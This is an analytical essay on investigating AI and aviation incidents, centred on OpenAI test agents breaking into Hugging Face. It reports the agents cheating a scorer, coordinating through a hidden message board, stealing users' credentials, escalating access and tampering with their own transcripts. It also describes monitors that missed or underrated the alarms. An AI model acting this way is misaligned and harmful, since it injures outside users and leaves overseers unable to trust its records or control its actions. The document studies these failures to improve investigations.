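Hugging Face's security system detected signs of the attack while it was happening, but accounts differ on what went wrong. noze reports that nothing combined the signals. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that an AI security agent did combine them, but rated the result too low to alert the on-call staff. Hugging Face said in its own disclosure that the combined signals revealed the break-in, which fits ZenML's version better. On either account, the system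 detected a problem but did not correctly assess its severity. An ethics committee might make the same mistake when a scanner flags a study's login page.

noze also pointed out that no outside forensic team had confirmed the timeline. Hugging Face had an interest in how the story came out, and so did OpenAI, which had contributed to it.

### OpenAI's investigation of itself

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood report. Its lawyers had retained outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike. In a July update, OpenAI said the experts' task was to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and how this had affected other companies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials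 on other platforms* (2026). OpenAI merged CrowdStrike's work into its own conclusions, so readers can't tell which findings the outside experts checked or whether they disagreed with any.

The report's account of the warnings before the break-in bears most directly on expertise. OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal software server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

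A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server. Responders found that somebody had taken it over with administrator rights. They rebuilt the server, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July. Responders had identified the message board nine days earlier, but the leaders of the response didn't know about it or didn't see why it mattered.

The people who made the repairs in early July were presumably good at security, and their repairs look competent. A security engineer who finds a compromised server wants to close the hole. A researcher who studies how models behave would probably have been more alarmed that agents built to work alone were cooperating, because the agents might look for another hole, as they did within a day or two. OpenAI similarly wrote that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in alignment, safety, security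 and post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A company with many kinds of experts can therefore still have an expertise gap when an alarm reaches only one kind.

A less flattering possibility is that the on-call staff understood the alarm but were reluctant to interrupt an expensive test. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasoning, and the company is still separately reviewing how it responds when a model misbehaves in training or testing. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

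OpenAI could also study how the models had been trained, which no outsider could do. It used AI to review the reasoning from millions of training and testing runs, and found that complex cheating had become more common during training that fed into the main model. Training sometimes rewarded this cheating. For instance, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it found a way to copy the original and got full credit. This is probably the most important finding about the cause of the incident, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked it.

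OpenAI also reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident, then tested the improved system on the same incident, so the result doesn't show how well the system would catch agents that misbehave in other ways.

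### Six days on site

OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood researchers for two days at the end of July. It asked them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August to deal with questions and gaps in their drafts. The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express, and stayed until ten each night.

For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also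 couldn't test how the main model would have behaved under other instructions, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

The extra visits changed the investigators' findings. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", which kept coming up in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would probably have described one of the agents' main coordinators as a project stage.

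OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer was yes. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs couldn't be exploited in the intended way, and impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

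Everything else was outside the researchers' scope, including how badly the agents had compromised either company, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had chosen the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue fell within that period, but none of the seven questions covered it.

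METR took no payment for the work. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

### Reading transcripts with a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 were that long, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them. Three people reading fourteen hours a day could finish two or three in six days.

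The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Copies of the model, often directing many others, searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a small number of excerpts for people to inspect. OpenAI's safeguards hindered the work at first, as Anthropic's had at Hugging Face, but OpenAI was present and could switch them off. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

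The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had tampered with their own records found 96 cases but missed the agent that had started the message board, even though it had tampered with its records too. Results could depend heavily on how the researchers defined what they were looking for. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier, looser searches had put the figure at around 50%.

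GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change so that it looked harmless. The model's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had another copy review the case, and it suggested that the write-up may have been too alarming because the other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

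The Oxford and SaferAI study of AI-written code suggests that human reviewers have a similar weakness, but they haven't been trained in much the same way as the agent they are reviewing. Running part of the analysis on an unrelated model would have been a useful check, though it would have meant either sending OpenAI's logs to a competitor or setting up a downloadable model on site, as Hugging Face did.

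The researchers tried to check the analysis themselves, but single messages and lines of reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of context. The agents had also developed their own jargon, such as calling an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way they thought the scorer would penalize. By the end, according to Wijk, the researchers felt conversational in this jargon. This sounds like the beginnings of interactional expertise, though in a much smaller language than that of Collins's physicists.

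Cotra, who had proposed sandwiching experiments, was now in the non-specialist's position. No specialist could judge the result at the end, because nobody had read all the transcripts.

To estimate how much of the board's activity came from agents in their transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They put the share at well over 95%. They also compared their reconstructed times with 20 exact times from OpenAI. They had no equivalent check for how deceptive an agent had been or why it joined the attack. The report is therefore more reliable on the order of events and the size of the attack than on the agents' motives, though many of its counts also came from AI classification.

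METR had already seen this pattern. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study published in May with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and at working out what an adversary might do. An investigator needs both skills to read the transcripts of agents that tried to fool a scorer. Models have improved since the spring, but the errors in July and August came from a newer model and look much the same.

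A worse possibility was that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. The researchers didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thought that would probably change with future models.

Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes. They still judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, and the reading-time estimate above supports this. But OpenAI chose how much time was available. Nobody knows how often the AI got a transcript wrong. At 100 hours per transcript, twelve people could read a random sample of 30 in about six weeks, which wouldn't replace the AI analysis but would give a rough estimate of its error rate.

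### Two accounts of the tampering

The METR and Redwood report and OpenAI's report are hard to reconcile on whether agents succeeded in altering the records of their actions, which matters to any future investigator. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained places where an agent had falsified the record. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. In one, the record showed "SPOOFTEST" where it should have shown "REAL". OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

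OpenAI may have meant different logs, or attempts to erase earlier entries, though nobody found that any such attempt had succeeded. The three researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it and their own were published, and their terms didn't allow them to check its claims, so nobody was responsible for settling the question. The question matters because if an agent can alter its transcript, an investigator who reads only transcripts needs a second record to compare them with, such as network logs that the agent can't reach. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out more skilful tampering that left no trace, although they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

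### Terms, scope and redactions

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers stated in it that, except where marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

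These limits are visible in the report, so readers can allow for them. OpenAI also commented on the draft more generally, and the researchers made corrections and adjusted its structure, emphasis and tone, but readers can't see what changed. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but stand by their conclusions. The footnote is unusually frank, and it confirms that the critics had a point.

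Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part, according to The Indian Express. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disputed that trade secrets justify such limits. She argued that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

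METR's defence is that OpenAI was more open than the terms suggest. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions during a very busy period, and twice extended the work when the researchers complained about gaps. The researchers called the exercise an excellent precedent. An OpenAI spokesperson called it an important one for the industry and promised to use what the company had learned to better support future independent investigations. OpenAI can also point out that its own report covers the whole period from May to July.

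The defence is fairly convincing on the transcripts, since OpenAI didn't have to let anyone in and the third visit made the report much better. It is weaker on scope, because nearly all the transcripts the researchers read came from a single week. Press reports that OpenAI confined the researchers to that week, such as Fortune's (2026), are slightly wrong about the formal dates. For the rest of the period, the public has only the account of OpenAI, whose own decisions are in question.

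METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood later spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving models, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had presented this kind of monitoring as one of its main protections against another such incident. By comparison, three people had six days to investigate the attack by 700 agents.

### Incidents at other companies

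Anthropic and Meta also reported rogue agents in 2026, on a smaller scale, according to The Indian Express. In October, METR published an outside review of just the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report.

The UK AI Security Institute published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said other incidents involving the institute and the security firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

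Even if that is true of the events, they could still have a common cause. If agents from different companies come up with the same trick under similar conditions, the reason may be something in how the whole industry trains or tests them. Someone would need transcripts from several companies to find out, and each company controls its own.

### The skills each team had

The table compares the skills and access of the three teams that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

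| Team | Main skills | What it couldn't examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and its forensic specialists | Securing servers, decoding disguised data, running an AI model in-house | The agents' reasoning, OpenAI's systems |
| OpenAI and its advisers, including CrowdStrike | Security, model training, alignment | Its own decisions from an independent position |
| METR and Redwood | Interpreting models' reasoning, designing AI-assisted analysis | The security damage, the training runs, OpenAI's decisions |

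Together, the investigations covered the technical questions quite well. They were weakest on independent security forensics inside OpenAI. CrowdStrike had the skills but was working for OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood were more independent, but they sent AI researchers, and their terms excluded the extent of the compromise. A forensic specialist on their team could have done little to assess it without wider terms.

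The published accounts don't mention anyone with a background in ethics on any of the teams, and the lawyers whose involvement is known were OpenAI's own. The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used some of them in the attack. Those users had no part in OpenAI's test. An ethics reviewer could have asked whether anyone told them what an agent had done in their name, and somebody should find out. The reviewer could also have asked who weighs the risk to outsiders before a test begins, which was already a question in the Linux and Encore cases. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, a question that none of the three reports set out to answer.

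None of the reports shows the work of someone trained to investigate how organisations make decisions. Such a person would have asked the on-call staff from 27 June what they knew about the message board and whom they told, and found out who had the authority to stop the test. The METR and Redwood researchers did interview OpenAI staff, but about the agents and the data. Transcripts can show why an agent joined the attack, but not why the people who saw the alarm let the test continue.

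## How aviation and cybersecurity investigators find their experts

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, decides in advance which kinds of expert to call when an airliner crashes in the United States. It keeps specialists on a duty rota, and those on duty must be reachable 24 hours a day. Less than 22 hours after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, NTSB investigators were examining the plane in Portland, according to InvestigateTV's *Fly By*.

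A senior investigator leads this "go team", and each of the other members investigates one subject. The NTSB's examples are engines, the airframe, hydraulic and electrical systems, air traffic control and weather. Another specialist studies human performance, including the crew's training, workload and fatigue, and the design of their equipment.

A fixed list of subjects to investigate helps when people don't know which expertise they lack. A weather specialist looks at the weather even if nobody suspects it. But the list presumably reflects past crashes, so it would help less with a new kind of failure.

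### Experts on loan

The NTSB has about 400 employees and far more work than they could do alone. NTSB's *The Party System* puts the caseload at about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus 500 in other kinds of transport. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives lower figures of 1,200 and 60, respectively. Even these come to about three cases a year per employee, counting those who don't investigate.

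The NTSB therefore borrows experts from organisations it calls parties. In a plane crash, these generally include the airline, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Each NTSB specialist leads a working group of people from the parties. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties. Many of the people handling the evidence therefore work for organisations that the findings could harm.

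The NTSB limits the role of outside experts in its investigations. The regulator is a party by law, but the NTSB chooses the other parties and treats participation as a privilege that confers no rights. It accepts only people with technical skills it needs, and it bars lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Party members report to the NTSB while they are on the investigation. They help gather the facts and check each group's factual report for accuracy, but NTSB staff do the analysis and write the final report.

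Parties to an NTSB investigation can submit their own proposed findings, which the agency publishes. The five board members then settle the final report in a public meeting, where the parties can't interact with them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, at least three of the five must be appointed for their technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of transport safety.

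A Boeing engineer can explain how a valve works, but the NTSB decides whether the valve caused the crash. This division is sensible, although whoever supplies the facts also has some control over which facts investigators can analyse.

### A jammed rudder and a missing study

The long investigation of the Boeing 737's rudder shows the benefits and risks of borrowing experts. In 1991, a United Airlines 737 crashed in Colorado Springs and killed 25 people. Investigators narrowed the cause to the wind or the rudder mechanism, according to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999). While Boeing and United were examining the rudder system, key parts disappeared for months, then turned up at a United facility in San Francisco. The NTSB considered this an honest mistake. It was less forgiving when the companies found rudder problems on another 737 and delayed telling the agency until they could run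 tests.

In 1994, another 737, USAir Flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh and killed all 132 people on board. The NTSB brought in a panel of independent hydraulics specialists, who proposed pumping hot fluid into a very cold rudder control unit. In the test, the valve inside jammed. A Boeing engineer who studied the data then noticed that such a jam could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. In 1999, the board concluded that this had most likely happened on Flight 427.

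The independent specialists had no product to protect, which probably made it easier for them to propose an extreme test. The Boeing engineer knew the valve well enough to understand the result. Boeing took its finding to the NTSB, and the redesign and retrofit cost well over $100 million. Jim Hall, then the agency's chairman, cited this as evidence that the party system works.

The system did worse with TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB recovered more than 95% of the aircraft from the sea. It set up more than 18 groups to study subjects including the flight recorders, aircraft performance, air traffic control and medical forensics. One question was whether the air conditioning unit was so close to the centre fuel tank that it caused flammable vapour to form there. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies to prove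 or disprove this.

Boeing had a study that showed potential vapour problems on 747s. Salon reports that the company released it only after three years, the involvement of a Senate subcommittee chairman and government auditors, and a freedom of information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions, which may well be true, but the investigation's specialists still couldn't analyse a study they didn't know existed.

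Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had chaired the subcommittee that oversees the NTSB, defended the party system by arguing that the parties keep each other honest, because each wants to avoid blame and has to convince the others. This seems right when an airline and a manufacturer disagree about evidence they can both see. The argument is weaker when the evidence is a manufacturer's internal studies, which no other party has read, or when two parties both gain from a delay, as Boeing and United may have in the rudder case.

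Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led groups of party members, was asked whether they had ever stalled, shaded the truth or misled him. He answered, "All the time." The agency can subpoena evidence but rarely does, because it prefers to rely on trust.

### RAND's review

Hall believed in the party system, but under political pressure over its conflicts of interest, he asked the think tank RAND to review it. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the system works well in most circumstances, despite conflicts that may damage, or appear to damage, an investigation. They were more worried about the agency's lack of training, equipment and facilities, which seriously threatened its ability to lead investigations and form expert teams.

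Cynthia Lebow, who directed the study, had given Congress some early results in May 1999. NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42, and their pay wasn't competitive. Among the most experienced employees, 40% reported getting no training.

These problems make the conflicts of interest worse. An overworked investigator who hasn't had training for years will rely more on the manufacturer's engineer and be less likely to notice when that engineer leaves something out. RAND similarly argued that the agency needed better training and staffing to assure its independence.

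RAND also wanted the NTSB to get more of its expertise from people with no stake in an investigation's outcome. It proposed including academics and private consultants fully in the party process, instead of calling them in for support. As a first step, the agency would survey federal laboratories, universities and independent companies to find out who could help with what, and sign agreements with them in advance.

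However, she opposed letting victims' families appoint experts as parties. She feared that lawyers would rush to sign up clients, and she pointed out that families don't usually know how planes are built. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the Flight 800 families, replied that investigators hired by families had found evidence that party members missed. This addresses her point about expertise, since families can hire people who know how planes are built. Her worry about lawsuits is more serious, but manufacturers are also preparing for lawsuits while they help the NTSB.

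Flight International reported that NTSB chairman Jim Hall blamed the White House's budget office for ignoring repeated requests for more investigators, while RAND called the agency "insular" for failing to use experts at other agencies and universities. Both complaints could be right. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, Hall also doubted that the NTSB could do without the parties' skills and still finish investigations in a reasonable time, unless it got far more money.

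By 2007, the NTSB had formal agreements with NASA and worked closely with several military laboratories. The Congressional Research Service found that these outsiders still largely played a supporting role. NTSB staff routinely consulted academics, but academics took part less fully than manufacturers did.

In 2000, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began a major effort to improve its staff's technical skills by setting up an academy. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the academy's costs exceeded its revenues by $3.9 million in fiscal year 2005. The academy used its available classrooms less than 10% of the time, and NTSB employees made up less than a fifth of its students. The NTSB expected to get 97% of its staff training for 2006 from other providers. It also hadn't worked out which core skills its staff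 needed.

More than twenty years after RAND's review, an audit found much the same problem at the NTSB. The agency had surveyed its staff about training in 2022 but left out some people in critical jobs. It still lacked comprehensive information on what skills its staff needed, how many had them, and where the gaps were. University ethics committees have far less money and staff to measure their expertise gaps than this widely respected agency, so it would be unfair to expect them to have done so already.

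The NTSB keeps the parties out of its analysis, but they can still press the board members who vote on it. After American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus, crashed in New York in 2001, both the airline and Airbus put board members under intense pressure over the final report, according to former NTSB chairman Ellen Engleman Conners. In a split vote, the board changed the order of the causes its staff had recommended, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training. Two members objected publicly.

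The members who wanted the change had a legitimate reason, since the new order matched the report's new safety recommendations. Conners said that lobbying had delayed investigations but never changed a result. Still, an outsider can't tell from the vote whether the lobbying had any effect.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks as the NTSB investigates crashes. Unlike the NTSB's staff, its members were government officials and company security experts with full-time jobs elsewhere. They first reviewed a flaw in Log4j, open-source software used around the world, and then a group of criminals who extorted companies and government agencies.

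The board's third review led to a much harsher report. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. In April 2024, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

The board also found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in a September 2023 post. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Readers of the post could hardly have known it was wrong. The board had no power to force Microsoft to answer, but it had enough expertise to keep asking.

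That review was still under way when senators held a hearing on the board in January 2024. In the hearing record, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024), Tarah Wheeler, the head of a cybersecurity company, compared the board to an imaginary NTSB in which the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer investigated crashes in their spare time. She thought the board's first two reports were so general that a similar report on a plane crash would have advised pilots not to fly into the ground.

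Wheeler wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators and the power to subpoena evidence. She opposed giving that power to the existing board, because board members from companies could use it against competitors and officials could use it to regulate indirectly. John Miller, who represented 80 large technology companies, said they were divided. Some thought the board needed security companies because those companies see so much of what attackers do, while others feared that board members would favour their own businesses.

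Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members and a group of part-time members whom the board could replace with similar experts when they had a conflict. This seems the most practical of the three positions, if someone keeps a list of replacements.

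CISA's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, instead proposed a board of up to 20 members, divided almost equally between federal officials and unpaid outsiders. Outside members could not take part in a review in which their employer had a financial interest. They could recommend a subpoena, but only federal members could discuss and vote on it. The draft also required outside members to hold a security clearance, which Wheeler had warned would drastically reduce the number of people available.

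The draft gave companies a reason to cooperate early. If a company handed over documents voluntarily or when the board first asked, nobody could use them in a lawsuit, and regulators couldn't take enforcement action based solely on them. If it waited for a subpoena, it lost those automatic protections. This gave companies that were merely cautious less reason to refuse, though a company with something to hide still might.

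In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks and had not published any findings on the breach.

A presidential order created the cyber board, so it had little protection, and its members lasted less than four years before they were dismissed. By contrast, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, and its members serve five-year terms after Senate confirmation. Herr had told the senators that Americans argued for about 50 years over the size and independence of the body that became the NTSB. The draft law would have made the cyber board more permanent, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the dismissals, because it left the board inside its parent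 department and put no explicit limit on the secretary's power to remove members.

### Using people who have a stake

In both fields, the people who know a system best often work for the company that made it or for one of its competitors. The table compares the main ways of dealing with this.

| Approach | Where the experts come from | How it limits conflicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Its own staff, plus specialists from the companies involved | Companies help with facts but not conclusions | Companies can withhold evidence |
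| RAND's proposal | The same, plus laboratories, universities and consultants | The agency depends less on the companies | Outsiders may not know the particular system |
| CISA's draft | Officials and unpaid outside experts | Members with a conflict step aside, and only officials vote on subpoenas | The most knowledgeable members may have to step aside |
| Wheeler's proposal | Full-time investigators | Investigators have no company jobs | Skilled people are scarce and expensive |
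| Herr's proposal | A full-time core and part-time experts | Substitutes replace members with a conflict | Each substitute needs similar skills |

The NTSB's approach lets investigators draw on experts who would otherwise have to step aside. Suppose the board under CISA's draft investigated another theft of a Microsoft signing key. A member from Microsoft would probably have to step aside, and so would a member who worked on cloud security at Google, because Google competes with Microsoft. Yet these are some of the people who know best how a very large cloud service should protect its keys. Under the NTSB's approach, Microsoft's engineers would be invited to explain the system, and the board's own staff would then decide what went wrong.

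Investigators who rely on a company's engineers need staff who can lead them. Those staff need interactional expertise, enough to know what to ask the engineer who designed a hydraulic valve. A law professor without that expertise would mostly record what the engineers said.

An ethics committee could divide the work the same way on a much smaller scale. For the counselling study, the developer could explain how the login page works, and a security engineer from another department could test it and write up the facts. The developer could check that report for errors. The committee would then decide whether to approve the study, without asking the developer to judge their own page.

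### Where AI differs

The NTSB has already investigated a fatal failure of an automated system. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The vehicle's recorded data showed that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

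The investigators also studied the people involved. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. The investigators would have missed much of this if they had examined only the code. The Tempe case suggests that the NTSB's methods can work on software when investigators can get a good record of what it did.

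An AI agent's escape from a sandbox would be harder to investigate, partly because fewer people could do it. NTSB staff get a lot of practice on accidents involving small private planes, which make up most of the air accidents they handle. Public investigations of AI agents are still rare, and many of the people who can interpret an agent's transcript work for AI companies or for small groups such as METR and Redwood. A strict rule against financial ties might exclude many of them. An AI investigation body could have its staff practice on small incidents and near misses, and so find out which skills it lacks before a serious case occurs.

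AI investigations also tend to have fewer opposing parties. After a plane crash, the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union often have reasons to check each other's accounts. A single AI company may have built the model, designed the test environment, run the computers and kept the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had its own logs, but if the escape had never left OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside party with logs. Researchers from rival companies could challenge OpenAI's account, but OpenAI would be reluctant to let them see how it trains its models.

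An AI incident can be harder to reproduce than a mechanical failure. Investigators can reheat a valve on a test bench, while an AI agent may act differently each time it gets the same task. However, a company can run thousands of copies of a model, which nobody can do with a crashed plane. If an agent tried to escape in one run out of 1,000, investigators would need about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would also need access to the model and would have to recreate the conditions, which is difficult when many agents have been messaging each other.

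Aircraft have also become harder to investigate. Lebow warned in 1999 that a large airliner has 30 million points of data and that a fault in one part can cause a fault in another, sometimes making it impossible to determine what happened. Backup systems that keep a plane flying may leave no permanent evidence of a failure. AI agents, by contrast, often leave far more text than anyone can read.

The biggest difference is who holds the evidence. Government investigators can usually reach a crashed plane, and airliners must carry flight recorders. In the Flight 800 investigation, the NTSB had nearly the whole aircraft but lacked an important study. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the model and its transcripts, and chose what the METR and Redwood researchers could see.

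Subpoena power would help, and the draft cyber law's protections for early cooperation would be worth copying. But investigators would still need to know what to ask for, such as the settings of the internal software server in OpenAI's case.

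## Rules and proposals on who should review and investigate

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that set competence requirements for people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The Act doesn't define necessary competence, so each organisation decides whether its own staff qualify. A personnel manager who knows discrimination law might well qualify without being able to recognise a security vulnerability. The Act relies mainly on the developer to make the system suitably secure.

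Article 70 is stricter about public authorities. Each member state must give its AI authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. An authority staffed only by security engineers or only by lawyers would break this rule. Governments must report to the European Commission every two years on whether their authorities' resources are adequate. Because these reports are self-assessments, and admitting a shortage means admitting a breach of the law, governments have a reason to understate shortages.

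Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, the Commission appoints a panel of independent scientific experts. They can warn the Commission about dangerous general-purpose models, and national authorities can ask them for help. That should suit small countries that can't afford a full set of specialists, provided that someone at the authority recognises when to ask.

Articles 68 and 70 have applied since August 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses.

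ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems, including what their auditors must be competent to do. A management system is the set of policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work, so a certificate is decent evidence that somebody is responsible for a company's sandbox but weak evidence that an AI agent can't escape it.

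A legal duty also doesn't produce the staff to carry it out. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorisation to operate and were missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system. Slow paperwork may explain some of this, but a department that isn't tracking its AI systems will have trouble deciding which of them need a security specialist.

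### Incidents that no outsider has to investigate

California and the EU both require AI companies to report some serious incidents, but neither required an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, reports that Californian officials thought the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

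Kara recommends that governments require an investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, including those that happen during training, testing or a company's internal use of a model. Other recommendations would help investigators. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did something, and companies that reported early and candidly might get some legal protection.

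Attribution matters because victims can't ask for an explanation until they know whom to ask. OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, CyberScoop).

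A rule that near misses must be reported depends on someone at the company recognising one. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. A reporting rule would have helped only if someone on that shift had understood that it applied.

Legal definitions can also exclude the incidents that prompted the law. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill would probably not cover the break-in, which began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

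CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has also called for an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. It wants the public to be able to report incidents, which seems useful for harms a company can't see in its logs, such as when a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice.

### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

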